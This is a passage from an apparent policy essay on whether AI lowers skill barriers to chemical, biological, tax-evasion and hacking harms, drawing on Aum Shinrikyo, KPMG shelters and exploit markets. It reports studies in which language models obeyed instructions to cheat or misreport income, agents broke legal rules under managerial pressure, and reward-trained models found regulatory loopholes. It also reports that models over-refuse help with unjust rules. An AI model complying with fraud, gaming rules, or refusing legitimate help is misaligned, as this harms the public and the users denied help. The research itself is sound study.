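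The cult's organisation held back both programmes. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's finding that the leaders ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but the cult took fright whenever they acted. In 1990 officers who knew nothing about any weapons arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

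### Is dangerous chemistry easier?

When Danzig presented the study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." His team suggested, as a rule of thumb, that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

Ouagrham-Gormley points out that biological weapons use living organisms, which react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, while chemical agents are more stable. Chemistry may therefore depend less on tacit knowledge than biology. If so, good explicit instructions would help a chemist more than a biologist, and so would an AI that supplies them.

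But Danzig's rule of thumb applies to people who are already trained, as Aum's chemists were. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the cult had chemists with advanced degrees, and that producing nerve agent on the scale it achieved would ordinarily take the backing of a state. Even for these chemists, the rule's estimate of "weeks" looks optimistic. Aum had chemical weapons facilities under construction in 1990 and first killed with sarin in 1994, although it had interrupted the work in between.

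Aum's chemical programme got further than its biological one, which may mean that chemistry is easier, or only that the cult had the right specialists for one project and the wrong ones for the other. Chemists worked on the chemistry, but a virologist ran the bacteriology. This case alone can't show which explanation is right, and the Islamic State's case doesn't settle the question either. The group had tens of thousands of fighters and ruled whole cities, yet the mustard agent it made between 2015 and 2017 was of low concentration, and a shortage of skill is only one possible reason.

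The Aum case shows that a private group with qualified chemists could make a nerve agent and kill people with it. It provides almost no evidence about whether unqualified members could have done so from the same recipe.

### What the chemical weapons inspectors say about AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, followed its Scientific Advisory Board's advice and set up a working group on AI. The group's mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and it reported in March 2026.

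The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also "lower the expertise and time required to design or modify toxic chemicals". It pays particular attention to automated laboratories, where software plans experiments and machines carry them out, sometimes for a remote customer. These laboratories are still mostly used in advanced research but are becoming commercial products. The report predicts "reduced dependence on tacit human expertise" and warns that this could change the signs by which inspectors recognise weapons work. It recommends that the OPCW monitor such laboratories, run technical exercises to test their capabilities, and keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis.

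The warning is official, but the report contains no measurements and doesn't estimate how much AI reduces the need for expertise, or for whom. Nearly every statement about misuse is hedged with "could" or "may". The claim that AI may "deskill" complex tasks relies on a review article about AI and synthetic biology, which is weak support for a conclusion about chemistry.

Its best-known evidence comes from a 2022 study in which researchers modified a commercial drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated tens of thousands. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the researchers produced only a list. They made none of the molecules and didn't know whether anyone could, and drug companies know how often compounds that look promising on paper fail. The OPCW working group claims less for the experiment than she seems to fear, saying only that such models can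 reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals and identify possible targets. Both can be right, because choosing a molecule is only part of making a weapon, and Aum used a nerve agent that was already well known.

Automated laboratories are a more serious challenge to her position, because if a machine does the bench work, nobody has to learn how to do it. She replies that new equipment brings new faults, and that noticing a fault and tracing its cause takes expertise. A former student of hers found that even the PCR machine, a standard device for copying DNA, automates only one step and creates problems that people still have to solve. Her reply fairly describes laboratories so far, but how long it will remain true depends on engineering, and we can't infer that from weapons programmes of the 1970s.

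### The dispute over "de-skilling"

"De-skilling" is the idea that a new technology removes the need for expertise. Ouagrham-Gormley says that people have claimed this about biological weapons since the 1980s, first because of earlier biotechnologies, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and now because of AI. In her view, they mistake access to instructions for skill each time. She says they also ignore the stages after designing or obtaining an agent, each of which needs different expertise and can ruin the work already done.

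She found that even veterans make the second mistake. In the interview she recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could, it was easy. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. American veterans reacted the same way.

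Failed warnings support her argument less than they appear to. After Aum's attacks, several senior US politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). That didn't happen, but we can't tell from this whether terrorists lacked the ability or the motive.

Her opponents argue that AI differs from the earlier technologies because it can answer questions, whereas a protocol is the same for every reader. The scientists who visited Stepnogorsk could see what was going wrong and suggest changes, and a chatbot can do some of this for anyone who describes the problem to it. The Belfer Center says that language models can help users troubleshoot and can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". The introduction to Wiblin's 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the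 biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange describes AI as dissolving the barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the fullest case that experts have overrated tacit knowledge all along, and that safety assessments which rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security. Their historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words what makes a technical project succeed. From conversations with three models released in 2024, they conclude that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

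The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can teach himself difficult chemistry without a chatbot. However, it fits Danzig's view that chemistry is easier to learn than biology, and it provides little evidence about biology. The conversations show that the models gave accurate guidance, but not that a beginner could have carried it out.

### Can a novice tell good advice from bad?

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that someone without basic knowledge of the field can't judge whether an AI's advice is correct. She cites recent experiments in which AI-written protocols and troubleshooting instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. An expert might catch them, but would still have to test the advice in the lab.

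A novice's inability to spot bad advice protects us less when the advice is rarely wrong, and models are improving. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task needs 20 correct pieces of advice, the novice can't spot any mistakes, and errors are independent. If each piece has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right about 36% of the time. At 99.5%, the figure is about 90%.

Her other argument doesn't weaken in this way. She says even perfect instructions are explicit knowledge, and reading them doesn't give anyone manual skill or the judgement to adjust for local conditions. She describes a postdoctoral researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique, with expert teachers beside him, which is more than any chatbot offers. He mastered it there but couldn't make it work after he returned home, apparently because of some difference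 between the two laboratories that nobody had measured.

An AI might still have helped him to find that difference sooner. AI seems most likely to weaken the barrier in this way, by shortening trial and error without eliminating it. Danzig's team concluded that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that in Aum's case this carried risks and provoked disruption. A group that needs fewer attempts gives the police fewer chances to interrupt it. Laboratory trials with novices are a better test of the size of this effect than further argument about the Soviet Union.

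Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't rule out AI contributing to a biological weapon. In the interview, she complains that people debating each new technology jump from zero to 100%. She thinks the useful question is whether it helps by nothing, half a percent or 10%, and she agrees that 10% would be a lot.

### A short and lopsided record

According to Bleek, only two known efforts outside government have tried to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon: Aum's, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and which the FBI attributed to the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins. Only the effort with the right expertise killed anyone, as the expertise barrier would predict. But with one success in two attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%, and even that assumes the two cases are typical.

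The known cases are probably not representative, because failed programmes tend to go unnoticed. When Aum sprayed its supposed anthrax from a building in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The Japanese authorities then concentrated on the chemical programme, because it had killed people, and apparently no one questioned members in detail about the biological one until Danzig's team began its interviews in 2008. If the cult had lost interest in 1994, we might know nothing about either programme. Other groups may have tried and given up without leaving a trace. If they failed for lack of skill, the barrier is stronger than the known cases suggest, but if they gave up because they were bored or frightened, their failures are not evidence about skill.

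State programmes are better documented, but harder to apply to a group planning a single attack. The Soviet Union wanted weapons that it could mass-produce and that met military standards, so its years of work overstate what such a group would need. However, the group also wouldn't have hundreds of specialists, or an institute willing to send a team to help.

Aum was also an unusual group, which makes it hard to generalize from. People who doubt that terrorists can use these weapons cite the cult's difficulties despite all its advantages, but *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the older literature, notes that their opponents cite the cult too. Bleek thinks that Aum's failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept. Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that secrecy causes some of the bungling, since any group in hiding has to value loyalty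 over competence. That probably makes a well-run successor to Aum less likely, but the cult's chemists produced sarin under the same secrecy and the same leaders.

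## Court records and experiments: tax and regulatory evasion

Someone who wants to escape a large tax bill usually needs outside help from an accountant, a lawyer and often a bank, and any of them can refuse. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, had chemists among its own members. Tax cases are therefore good for studying the effect of experts' refusals. They are also better documented than secret weapons programmes, because courts and legislatures can make firms hand over their emails.

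### Avoidance, evasion and the area between

US law allows tax *avoidance*, which means arranging one's affairs to owe as little tax as possible. *Evasion* is a wilful attempt to escape tax that a person owes. It is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000 and up to five years in prison, according to *Regulating Tax Lawyering*, a chapter of a CALI textbook on legal ethics. A lawyer may help with avoidance but not with evasion.

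The simplest evasion, leaving income off the return, requires no expert. Experts matter more when the taxpayer has a legal argument that might not survive in court. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) call a scheme "viable" if it has enough legal basis to escape penalties, and "correct" if a court would uphold it. Many schemes are viable without being correct, and the people who use them hope to avoid an audit.

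A taxpayer can support such a scheme by buying an *opinion letter*, in which a professional estimates how well the scheme would stand up to a challenge. The letter protects the client partly because an independent professional has signed it. An AI could write the same analysis for almost nothing, but a person would still have to sign it, and people at a bank would still have to agree to lend the money that some schemes need.

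### When a refusal prevents wrongdoing

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither plan misconduct nor gain most from it, but could have prevented it. Kraakman's "gatekeeper liability" falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The threat of punishment turns them into "de facto cops on the beat". For this to work, the wrongdoer must need their help, and they must be able to block him whatever alternatives the market offers. If another accountant will do the job, the first one's refusal only briefly delays the client.

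Some invented numbers show how demanding that condition is. Suppose 95% of advisers would refuse a certain request, and each decides independently. The chance that everyone refuses a client who asks n of them is

0.95ⁿ

which is 36% for 20 advisers and 8% for 50. Even a very honest profession gives little protection against a persistent client.

Reporting helps much more. If one refusal in ten leads to a report that ends the attempt, the client has only about a 34% chance of finding a willing adviser first, however long he keeps asking. If he needs an accountant, a lawyer and a bank, and has to search for each in the same way, his chance of finding all three drops to about 4%. But their duty of confidentiality often prevents lawyers from reporting, and the assumption that professionals decide independently is weak. A firm that refuses may lose business to a rival that doesn't, and one willing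 firm can serve hundreds of clients.

### The KPMG shelters

The best-documented example is KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 235 boxes of documents from the firm and others. Its report, *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), found that KPMG sold four questionable tax products to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001, for over $124 million in fees.

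People inside the firm objected. The main technical reviewer of one product withheld his approval for months while his superiors expressed dismay. He then wrote that he "would prefer not to be associated with it", but could reluctantly accept the firm issuing a favourable opinion.

Another tax professional at KPMG argued against registering a shelter with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), even if the law required it. An average deal brought in $360,000 in fees, and he put the maximum penalty at $31,000. The penalty was therefore less than a tenth of the fees, even if detection and conviction had been certain. He added that a firm that registered its shelters couldn't compete, because the industry norm was not to register any. Ernst & Young, PricewaterhouseCoopers and several banks were also selling abusive shelters. Kraakman's theory predicts that gatekeeping will fail in this situation.

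The need for several professions didn't prevent the tax shelters either. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the shelters could not have worked without law firms, banks and investment advisers, all of which took part for substantial fees. One law firm issued hundreds of nearly identical opinion letters, in many cases apparently without speaking to the client. KPMG had recruited these professionals in advance, so clients didn't have to find them.

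Prosecutors ended the business. The criminal case covered three of the Senate's four products and one other, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly. In August 2005 KPMG admitted to a fraud that had created at least $11 billion in false tax losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The $456 million had three parts:

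| Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Failing to register the shelters |
| $128 million | Fees the firm had earned on them |
| $228 million | Tax the IRS could no longer collect, because KPMG had withheld documents until the time limit passed |

KPMG also had to close its practice advising wealthy individuals on tax, stop dealing in ready-made tax products and accept an outside monitor for three years. In return, the government deferred the criminal charge. It dropped the case in January 2007 because the firm had met the terms, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

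The cases against individuals went less smoothly. Prosecutors charged 19 people, but in July 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because the government had pressured KPMG not to pay their legal fees (JURIST, *Federal judge dismisses charges against 13 KPMG defendants*, 2007). The trial of four others ended in December 2008 with three convictions and one acquittal (TaxProf Blog, *3 Convictions, 1 Acquittal in KPMG Tax Shelter Trial*, 2008).

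Gatekeepers failed here, and direct punishment of the firm succeeded. This fits the argument in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) that such liability is worth having only if it deters more cheaply than holding individuals and companies directly responsible, which is very hard to establish. Perkins's *The Tax Lawyer as Gatekeeper* (2014) adds that the tax lawyer's gatekeeping role is imprecise and inconsistent, and creates conflicts with clients. Professional norms still existed, but a norm that most of a profession accepts does little if a few willing members can supply the whole market. Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers* describes an organised tax bar that supported reforms against shelters while individual tax lawyers were deeply involved in them.

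### Prevented, or reserved for the rich?

KPMG sold its tax shelters only to the very wealthy. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment of 19 Individuals Filed in KPMG Criminal Tax Fraud Case* (2005) alleges that the sellers approached only people who needed at least $10 million or $20 million in losses, and charged 5–7% of the sum sheltered. The cheapest deal therefore cost around half a million dollars. An IRS analysis of the best-selling product found 186 users who had claimed $4.4 billion in losses, an average of about $24 million each.

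The minimum excluded people whom a percentage fee alone would not have. It probably existed because a complex deal takes about the same professional time whatever its size. If that time costs $300,000 and the client pays tax at 40%, the scheme saves money only for someone with more than $750,000 to shelter. If AI cut the cost to $3,000, that threshold would fall to $7,500.

For rich Americans in the late 1990s, expertise in abusive tax shelters was hardly scarce. KPMG ran a telemarketing centre that called thousands of companies about one product, and Senate investigators concluded that some buyers would otherwise have been unable or unwilling to use such schemes. Other taxpayers had almost no access to this expertise. In this case, the scarcity of expertise limited who could evade tax more than it prevented evasion.

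However, refusals may still prevent some evasion, because prosecutors investigate schemes that somebody agreed to sell, and a client whom every adviser turned away leaves no court record. There is also a limit to how far cheaper schemes would spread. Shelters depend on going unnoticed, and one that a million people used would quickly draw attention, as Herley's mass attacks do. The IRS published notices against three of the four KPMG products after only a few hundred sales.

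It is also easy to overstate how much tax depends on this barrier. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, but the IRS estimate they cite covers all unpaid tax, including tax on income that people simply don't declare.

### Asking a person or a machine to cheat

Court records don't show how often people refuse to cheat for someone else, but experiments can. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people could have another person or a machine cheat for them.

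In the first study, 597 people watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting sixes earned the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them.

| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
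| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it.

The third study compared human and machine helpers. The researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and paid another 975 people for following them. Four language models did the same job as the second group. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Many of the human helpers reported honestly instead and lost money by doing so.

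The fourth study used a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. They could delegate the declaration, and full cheating meant declaring nothing. The models followed about 60% of fully dishonest instructions in this task, compared with about 95% in the dice task. Across the two tasks, human helpers followed about 25% to 40% of such instructions.

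People asked machines for only slightly more tax evasion than they asked of human helpers. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Most of the difference in actual evasion came from how readily the helpers complied. Warnings made the models comply less often with requests to misreport income, but usually didn't stop them entirely. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions.

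In a supplementary experiment, people chose a helper after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest helpers, whether human or machine. Shopping around in this way lets people get past honest gatekeepers.

These percentages don't carry over to real accountants, because the stakes were tiny and the human helpers couldn't lose a licence or earn a $360,000 fee. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

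### Why willingness matters separately from skill

Typing a false number into a tax return takes no skill, so Köbis's tax task measured only one of the two things that an evader needs from a professional. Roughly,

chance of useful help = chance the helper agrees × chance the helper can do the job

A gain in skill is more dangerous in a helper that refuses less often. Suppose an accountant agrees to 5% of improper requests and does 90% of those jobs well. The client gets useful help 4.5% of the time. A model that agrees to 60% of the requests but does only 10% of those jobs well gives useful help 6% of the time. If the model became as skilled as the accountant but no more willing, that figure would rise to 54%. The 60% comes from the tax task, and the other numbers are invented.

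Newer tests show that models are much less likely to help with some requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines how models respond when users ask for help getting around a rule. Models gave usable advice in only 4.2% of cases when the rule was an ordinary one that deserved to be followed, and in only 24.6% when it was unjust, absurd or illegitimate. But these users openly asked how to break a rule, whereas Köbis's participants delegated a task and said how they wanted it done.

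*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave AI agents business tasks that came with a legal rule. Most models followed a strictly worded rule every time when they had no other incentive, but hints from a manager or pressure from an employee led to many violations. Stating the penalty also made the agents follow the rule less often, perhaps because it prompted the kind of calculation that KPMG's tax professional made. An agent doing a company's accounts may therefore be a weaker gatekeeper than a chatbot answering a stranger's blunt question.

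### Searching the law for gaps

Skill is also a barrier, and Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) warned early that AI could lower it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), he imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find new loopholes, including some that people would never notice.

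In *Shelter Check*, Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek (2022) proposed using AI to find tax-minimization strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down. They warned that if large accounting or law firms found the strategies first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury".

To test how close this is, the same team has since reconstructed 36 past tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each took at least nine hours of expert work. Many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the full set would cost more than $320,000. The researchers then gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. An expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

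One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing like it. In a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), they say the strategy would probably lose in court. They think it poses little danger to the Treasury but call it a "wake-up call". It received full marks, which were supposed to mean that a strategy works legally, so the count of 11 may be too high.

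The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. The team altered all 36 strategies so that none could work and no expert would accept them. Three newer reasoning models still judged between 12 and 20 viable, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control), judged 31 viable. An untrained person relying on such advice could easily choose a scheme that fails, and might not find out until an audit years later.

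Other tests from 2025 also found uneven ability. GPT-4o could analyse a known inconsistency in the tax code but struggled to find it without an expert's guidance, according to *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025). In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), the strongest models only sometimes exploited ambiguous tax rules. All these models are well behind current ones, so their scores are better read as a minimum for current ability than as a limit on it.

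In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known gaps. They then trained an open-weight model by rewarding it for strategies that scored well under the rules, without telling it to look for gaps. The model rediscovered 61% of the gaps that the authorities later closed.

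The training contributed less than that figure suggests. The same model found 54% without it when the researchers sampled many answers. On rule systems from fictional worlds, sampling alone did better than training, by 61% to 52%. The real gaps were also public knowledge, so the model may have remembered some of them. A greater concern for regulators is that four other open-weight models, all fairly small, found between 46% and 52% of the historical gaps after the same training.

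Liu and colleagues also found that models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to get the highest score. A company could therefore obtain loopholes without asking for anything improper, or even knowing it had found them. A regulator could search a draft rule for loopholes in the same way, but experts would have to check the results.

There is little evidence of real AI-assisted evasion. None of these studies identifies a taxpayer who evaded tax with an AI's help, and Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of economic damage. Such cases would be hard to spot because a tax return doesn't show whether a person or a model designed the scheme behind it. Blair-Stanek's team has given all 36 strategies to IRS researchers but published only five.

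### The people who couldn't afford advice

The prices that kept most people out of abusive tax shelters also kept them from lawful tax advice. Someone who can't pay an accountant may miss a deduction Congress intended them to have. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, notes that the models can explain tax rules and identify deductible expenses without professional fees, though general-purpose models have also given legally incorrect advice.

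In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys with expertise in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury found chatbots' legal advice incomplete, inaccurate and at times dangerous. The chatbots answered without asking for the facts a sound analysis needs, and encouraged some users to go ahead without a lawyer. What people tell a chatbot may also lack the legal protection that covers a conversation with an attorney.

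These are serious faults, but the lawyers were judging the advice by professional standards. A family facing foreclosure that can't afford a lawyer may otherwise have only a web search or no help at all, so the advice benefits them if it improves on that. It could still leave them worse off if confident bad advice leads them to give up a right they would otherwise have kept.

Refusals have a downside here too. In *Blind Refusal*, models declined to help with unjust or absurd rules about 60% of the time, even when the request involved no dangerous knowledge. A wealthy person facing such a rule can ask a lawyer whether it applies to him and pay her to contest it if it doesn't.

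## Prices and labour: fraud and exploit development

KPMG's fees kept most taxpayers out of abusive tax shelters, and prices in criminal markets can also show who couldn't afford a skill. Two other signs of scarce skill in fraud and hacking are the number of people a criminal business needs and the opportunities that criminals know about but never use.

Prices are easy to find but hard to interpret. If the price of breaking into an email account doubles, skilled hackers may have become scarcer, or email providers may have improved their security. Knowing how many jobs hackers sell helps to distinguish between some of the possible explanations.

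| What changes | Price | Number of sales |
|---|---|---|
| More people, or more programs, have the skill | Falls | Rises |
| Targets become better secured | Rises | Falls |
| Police make selling riskier | Rises | Falls |
| More customers want the service | Rises | Rises |

AI can affect the first two rows at once, since the same model can help a criminal find a flaw and a software company repair it. The price could therefore stay steady despite two large changes, if they cancel out.

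### What an exploit cost before capable AI

The most expensive exploits are *zero-days*, which use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied about 200 of them for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Once somebody had found a usable flaw, the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. According to Threatpost, developers finished 71% within 30 days, and the slowest took two and a half years. These figures cover only completed exploits, so they leave out time spent on abandoned attempts.

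RAND concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, but an intelligence agency can afford prices that most criminals can't. In 2016 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits from researchers and resold them to governments, offered up to $1.5 million for one that could take over an iPhone remotely. Its customers may have paid even more. One firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list, according to the reading notes of blkstone (2017), *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*.

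Labour accounted for little of the price. If an expert's time costs $2,000 a day (an invented figure), 22 days come to $44,000, or about 3% of $1.5 million. An iPhone exploit surely takes longer than the median, and developers also have to buy products to test and keep the exploit working on new versions, but RAND found that the value to the buyer and the shortage of supply mattered more than the hours worked. An AI that did the 22 days' work for free would therefore barely lower the price by saving wages, but it could lower it a great deal by letting more people compete to supply the exploit.

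Prices at the top of the market kept rising. In 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, offered between $5 million and $7 million for an iPhone exploit. Language models could write software by then, but we can't conclude from the rise in prices that they had made no difference, because Apple had also made its phones much harder to attack.

### Searching software that nobody had checked

Prices for iPhone exploits are a poor guide to the neglected routers and printers that worried the Ptaceks. An expert needs almost as long to study an obscure program as a popular one, and an attacker can make money from far fewer victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work more cheaply.

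Researchers downloaded 200 Chrome browser add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search their code for flaws. This produced 54 reports of flaws. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent on the 35 false alarms.

Carlini and colleagues thought that spending $270 to find three flaws in add-ons with few users was too expensive for criminals. They compared the cost with the average reward of $501 that companies with millions of users pay people who report a flaw of the same general type. Three such rewards would more than cover the $270, so their argument depends on how few people use the add-ons. If a flaw's value were proportional to the number of users, one worth $501 in a product with a million users would be worth about 50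 cents in an add-on with a thousand. The three flaws would then be worth about $1.50 in total, and the search would have to become about 180 times cheaper to break even.

That assumption is crude, because a criminal wouldn't earn the same amount from a flaw as someone who honestly reports it for a reward. A thief who used one of these flaws to empty a single bank account could recover the $270 at once. A 180-fold fall in cost is also plausible. The same paper found that GPT-4o mini, released less than two years after the original GPT-4, was more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch and better at picking out passwords in emails.

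In this experiment the model found flaws but couldn't yet build and test working exploits for them, so a criminal would still have needed a skilled person to do that. If AI agents take over that step too, as the researcher the Ptaceks consulted expected, the supply of exploits for ordinary software will grow much faster than one would infer from the prices of iPhone exploits.

### Hiring a hacker

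Someone who can't hack can pay for a single break-in. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that analysts at the security company SecureWorks, who monitored hacking forums, put the average price of breaking into a personal Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook account at $129.

For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into Gmail accounts. The accounts were realistic but belonged to invented people, and the researchers had created them with Google's permission. Ten services never answered, and nine turned the job down, although some had advertised it. Three were frauds. Only five made a real attempt, and three of those got in.

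| Service | Advertised price | Last price quoted | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $230 | $307 | Got into the account |
| B | $383 | $383 | Got into the account |
| C | $92 | $100 | Obtained the password only |
| D | $77 | $184 | Failed |
| E | $123 | $383 | Got into the account |

Service A charged $460 for a later job, so successful access cost between $307 and $460. That is two to four times the SecureWorks average, although the two studies are a couple of years apart. Several services that never attempted anything advertised prices below $50. An average of advertised prices includes sellers who can't do the work, so it makes skill look more abundant than it is.

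Service A's advertised price for a Gmail account rose from $123 in early 2017 to $384 in October 2018. Mirian and colleagues suggest that Google's stronger protections and a shrinking market both contributed. The small number of sales fits that explanation. Google traced the three successful services' login attempts to 372 targeted accounts over seven months, whereas ready-made phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year. When Google required a code sent by text message, the attackers supplied a valid one for only 34% of accounts.

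The hackers' work was mostly persistence. They sent each target an average of about ten deceptive emails over as long as 25 days, and some hackers asked the customer for personal details that were already on the target's website. The three successful services used the same automated login system, so they may have depended on the same few programmers. If so, counting the sellers overstates how many people had the skill.

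Unreliable sellers were themselves a barrier. A customer who knows nothing about hacking can't tell in advance which of 27 services are genuine, and some demand payment first. A customer who uses an AI model instead doesn't have to trust a criminal, though the model may refuse or fail.

### The Uber logins

In 2016 two young men stole data on 57 million users of the taxi company Uber. Adrian Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, uses the case to argue that there were far more easy targets than criminals to attack them. By his account, the pair hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords on GitHub, a website where companies store their code. It gave them more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came out on top. Sanabria writes that they had time to use only one other set of logins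 before their arrest, which left 99.997% untouched. (Two out of 100,000 would leave 99.998%.)

The court documents support the outline of this story but not the figure of 100,000. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), an appeal by the Uber security chief whom a jury had convicted of covering up the breach, describes how the hackers entered Uber's private GitHub account and found keys to its cloud storage there. It doesn't give the number of other logins they had. Sullivan's brief, *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2023), quotes a statement in the trial record that they obtained "a number of" access keys, but those were keys to the storage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Plead Guilty to Uber and Lynda.com Hacks* confirms that they used a custom-built tool to test leaked corporate logins. Courthouse News reported that one of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, testified that they had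 copied the method from online forums and had no particular company in mind at first. Sanabria gives no source for the figure, so it remains unconfirmed.

The number of logins they used is also uncertain. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* refers to demands on "several victim corporations" but describes only Uber and LinkedIn, the owner of the training site Lynda.com. One company could account for many logins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach* reports that the British data regulator found the hackers had identified the GitHub passwords of 12 Uber employees. If other companies averaged 12 as well, 100,000 logins would belong to about 8,300 companies, and many of those may have had nothing worth a ransom. Sanabria's main point still holds if his total is roughly right, because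 even if the pair had used 1,000 logins, 99% would have been left unused.

His explanation for why they stopped is weaker. Uber discovered who they were in January 2017, and its representatives met both men and had them sign confidentiality agreements in their real names. Prosecutors date the end of the conspiracy to that month. But Uber kept the breach secret until late 2017, and the pair pleaded guilty only in 2019. The authorities therefore didn't know about the breach for most of 2017, yet prosecutors describe no further extortion in that time. The pair may have been satisfied with the $100,000 Uber had paid them, or frightened because Uber now knew their names. Criminals can pass up opportunities because of fear or limited ambition, as well as a lack of skill.

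Skill and labour still limited what they could do. Besides the programmer, they relied on someone described in the plea agreements as a "technically proficient hacker", who found the valuable files in Uber's storage. They spent three weeks negotiating with Uber. When LinkedIn tried to identify them instead of paying, they gave up. To make money from the other logins, someone would have had to read through each company's files, judge what they were worth and conduct another negotiation. Language models can now read and assess files in bulk.

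Using stolen logins could also be much more profitable than the Uber extortion. *Hacker Who Testified Against Uber Exec Cops To Slack Heist* (Atkins, 2022) reported that a hacker who had testified at Sullivan's trial admitted in 2022 to using stolen logins for the workplace chat service Slack to monitor executives' messages and steal over $4 million in cryptocurrency. The article does not connect those logins to the ones from 2016.

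### Forced labour in scam compounds

Some frauds consist almost entirely of conversation. In a typical investment scam, the fraudster befriends a stranger online and chats for weeks or months before suggesting a deposit on a fake trading site. He has to remember what the victim has told him, answer at the right hours and calm any doubts. As in the Nigerian scams that Herley studied, most of the labour goes into the replies, which until recently a human had to write.

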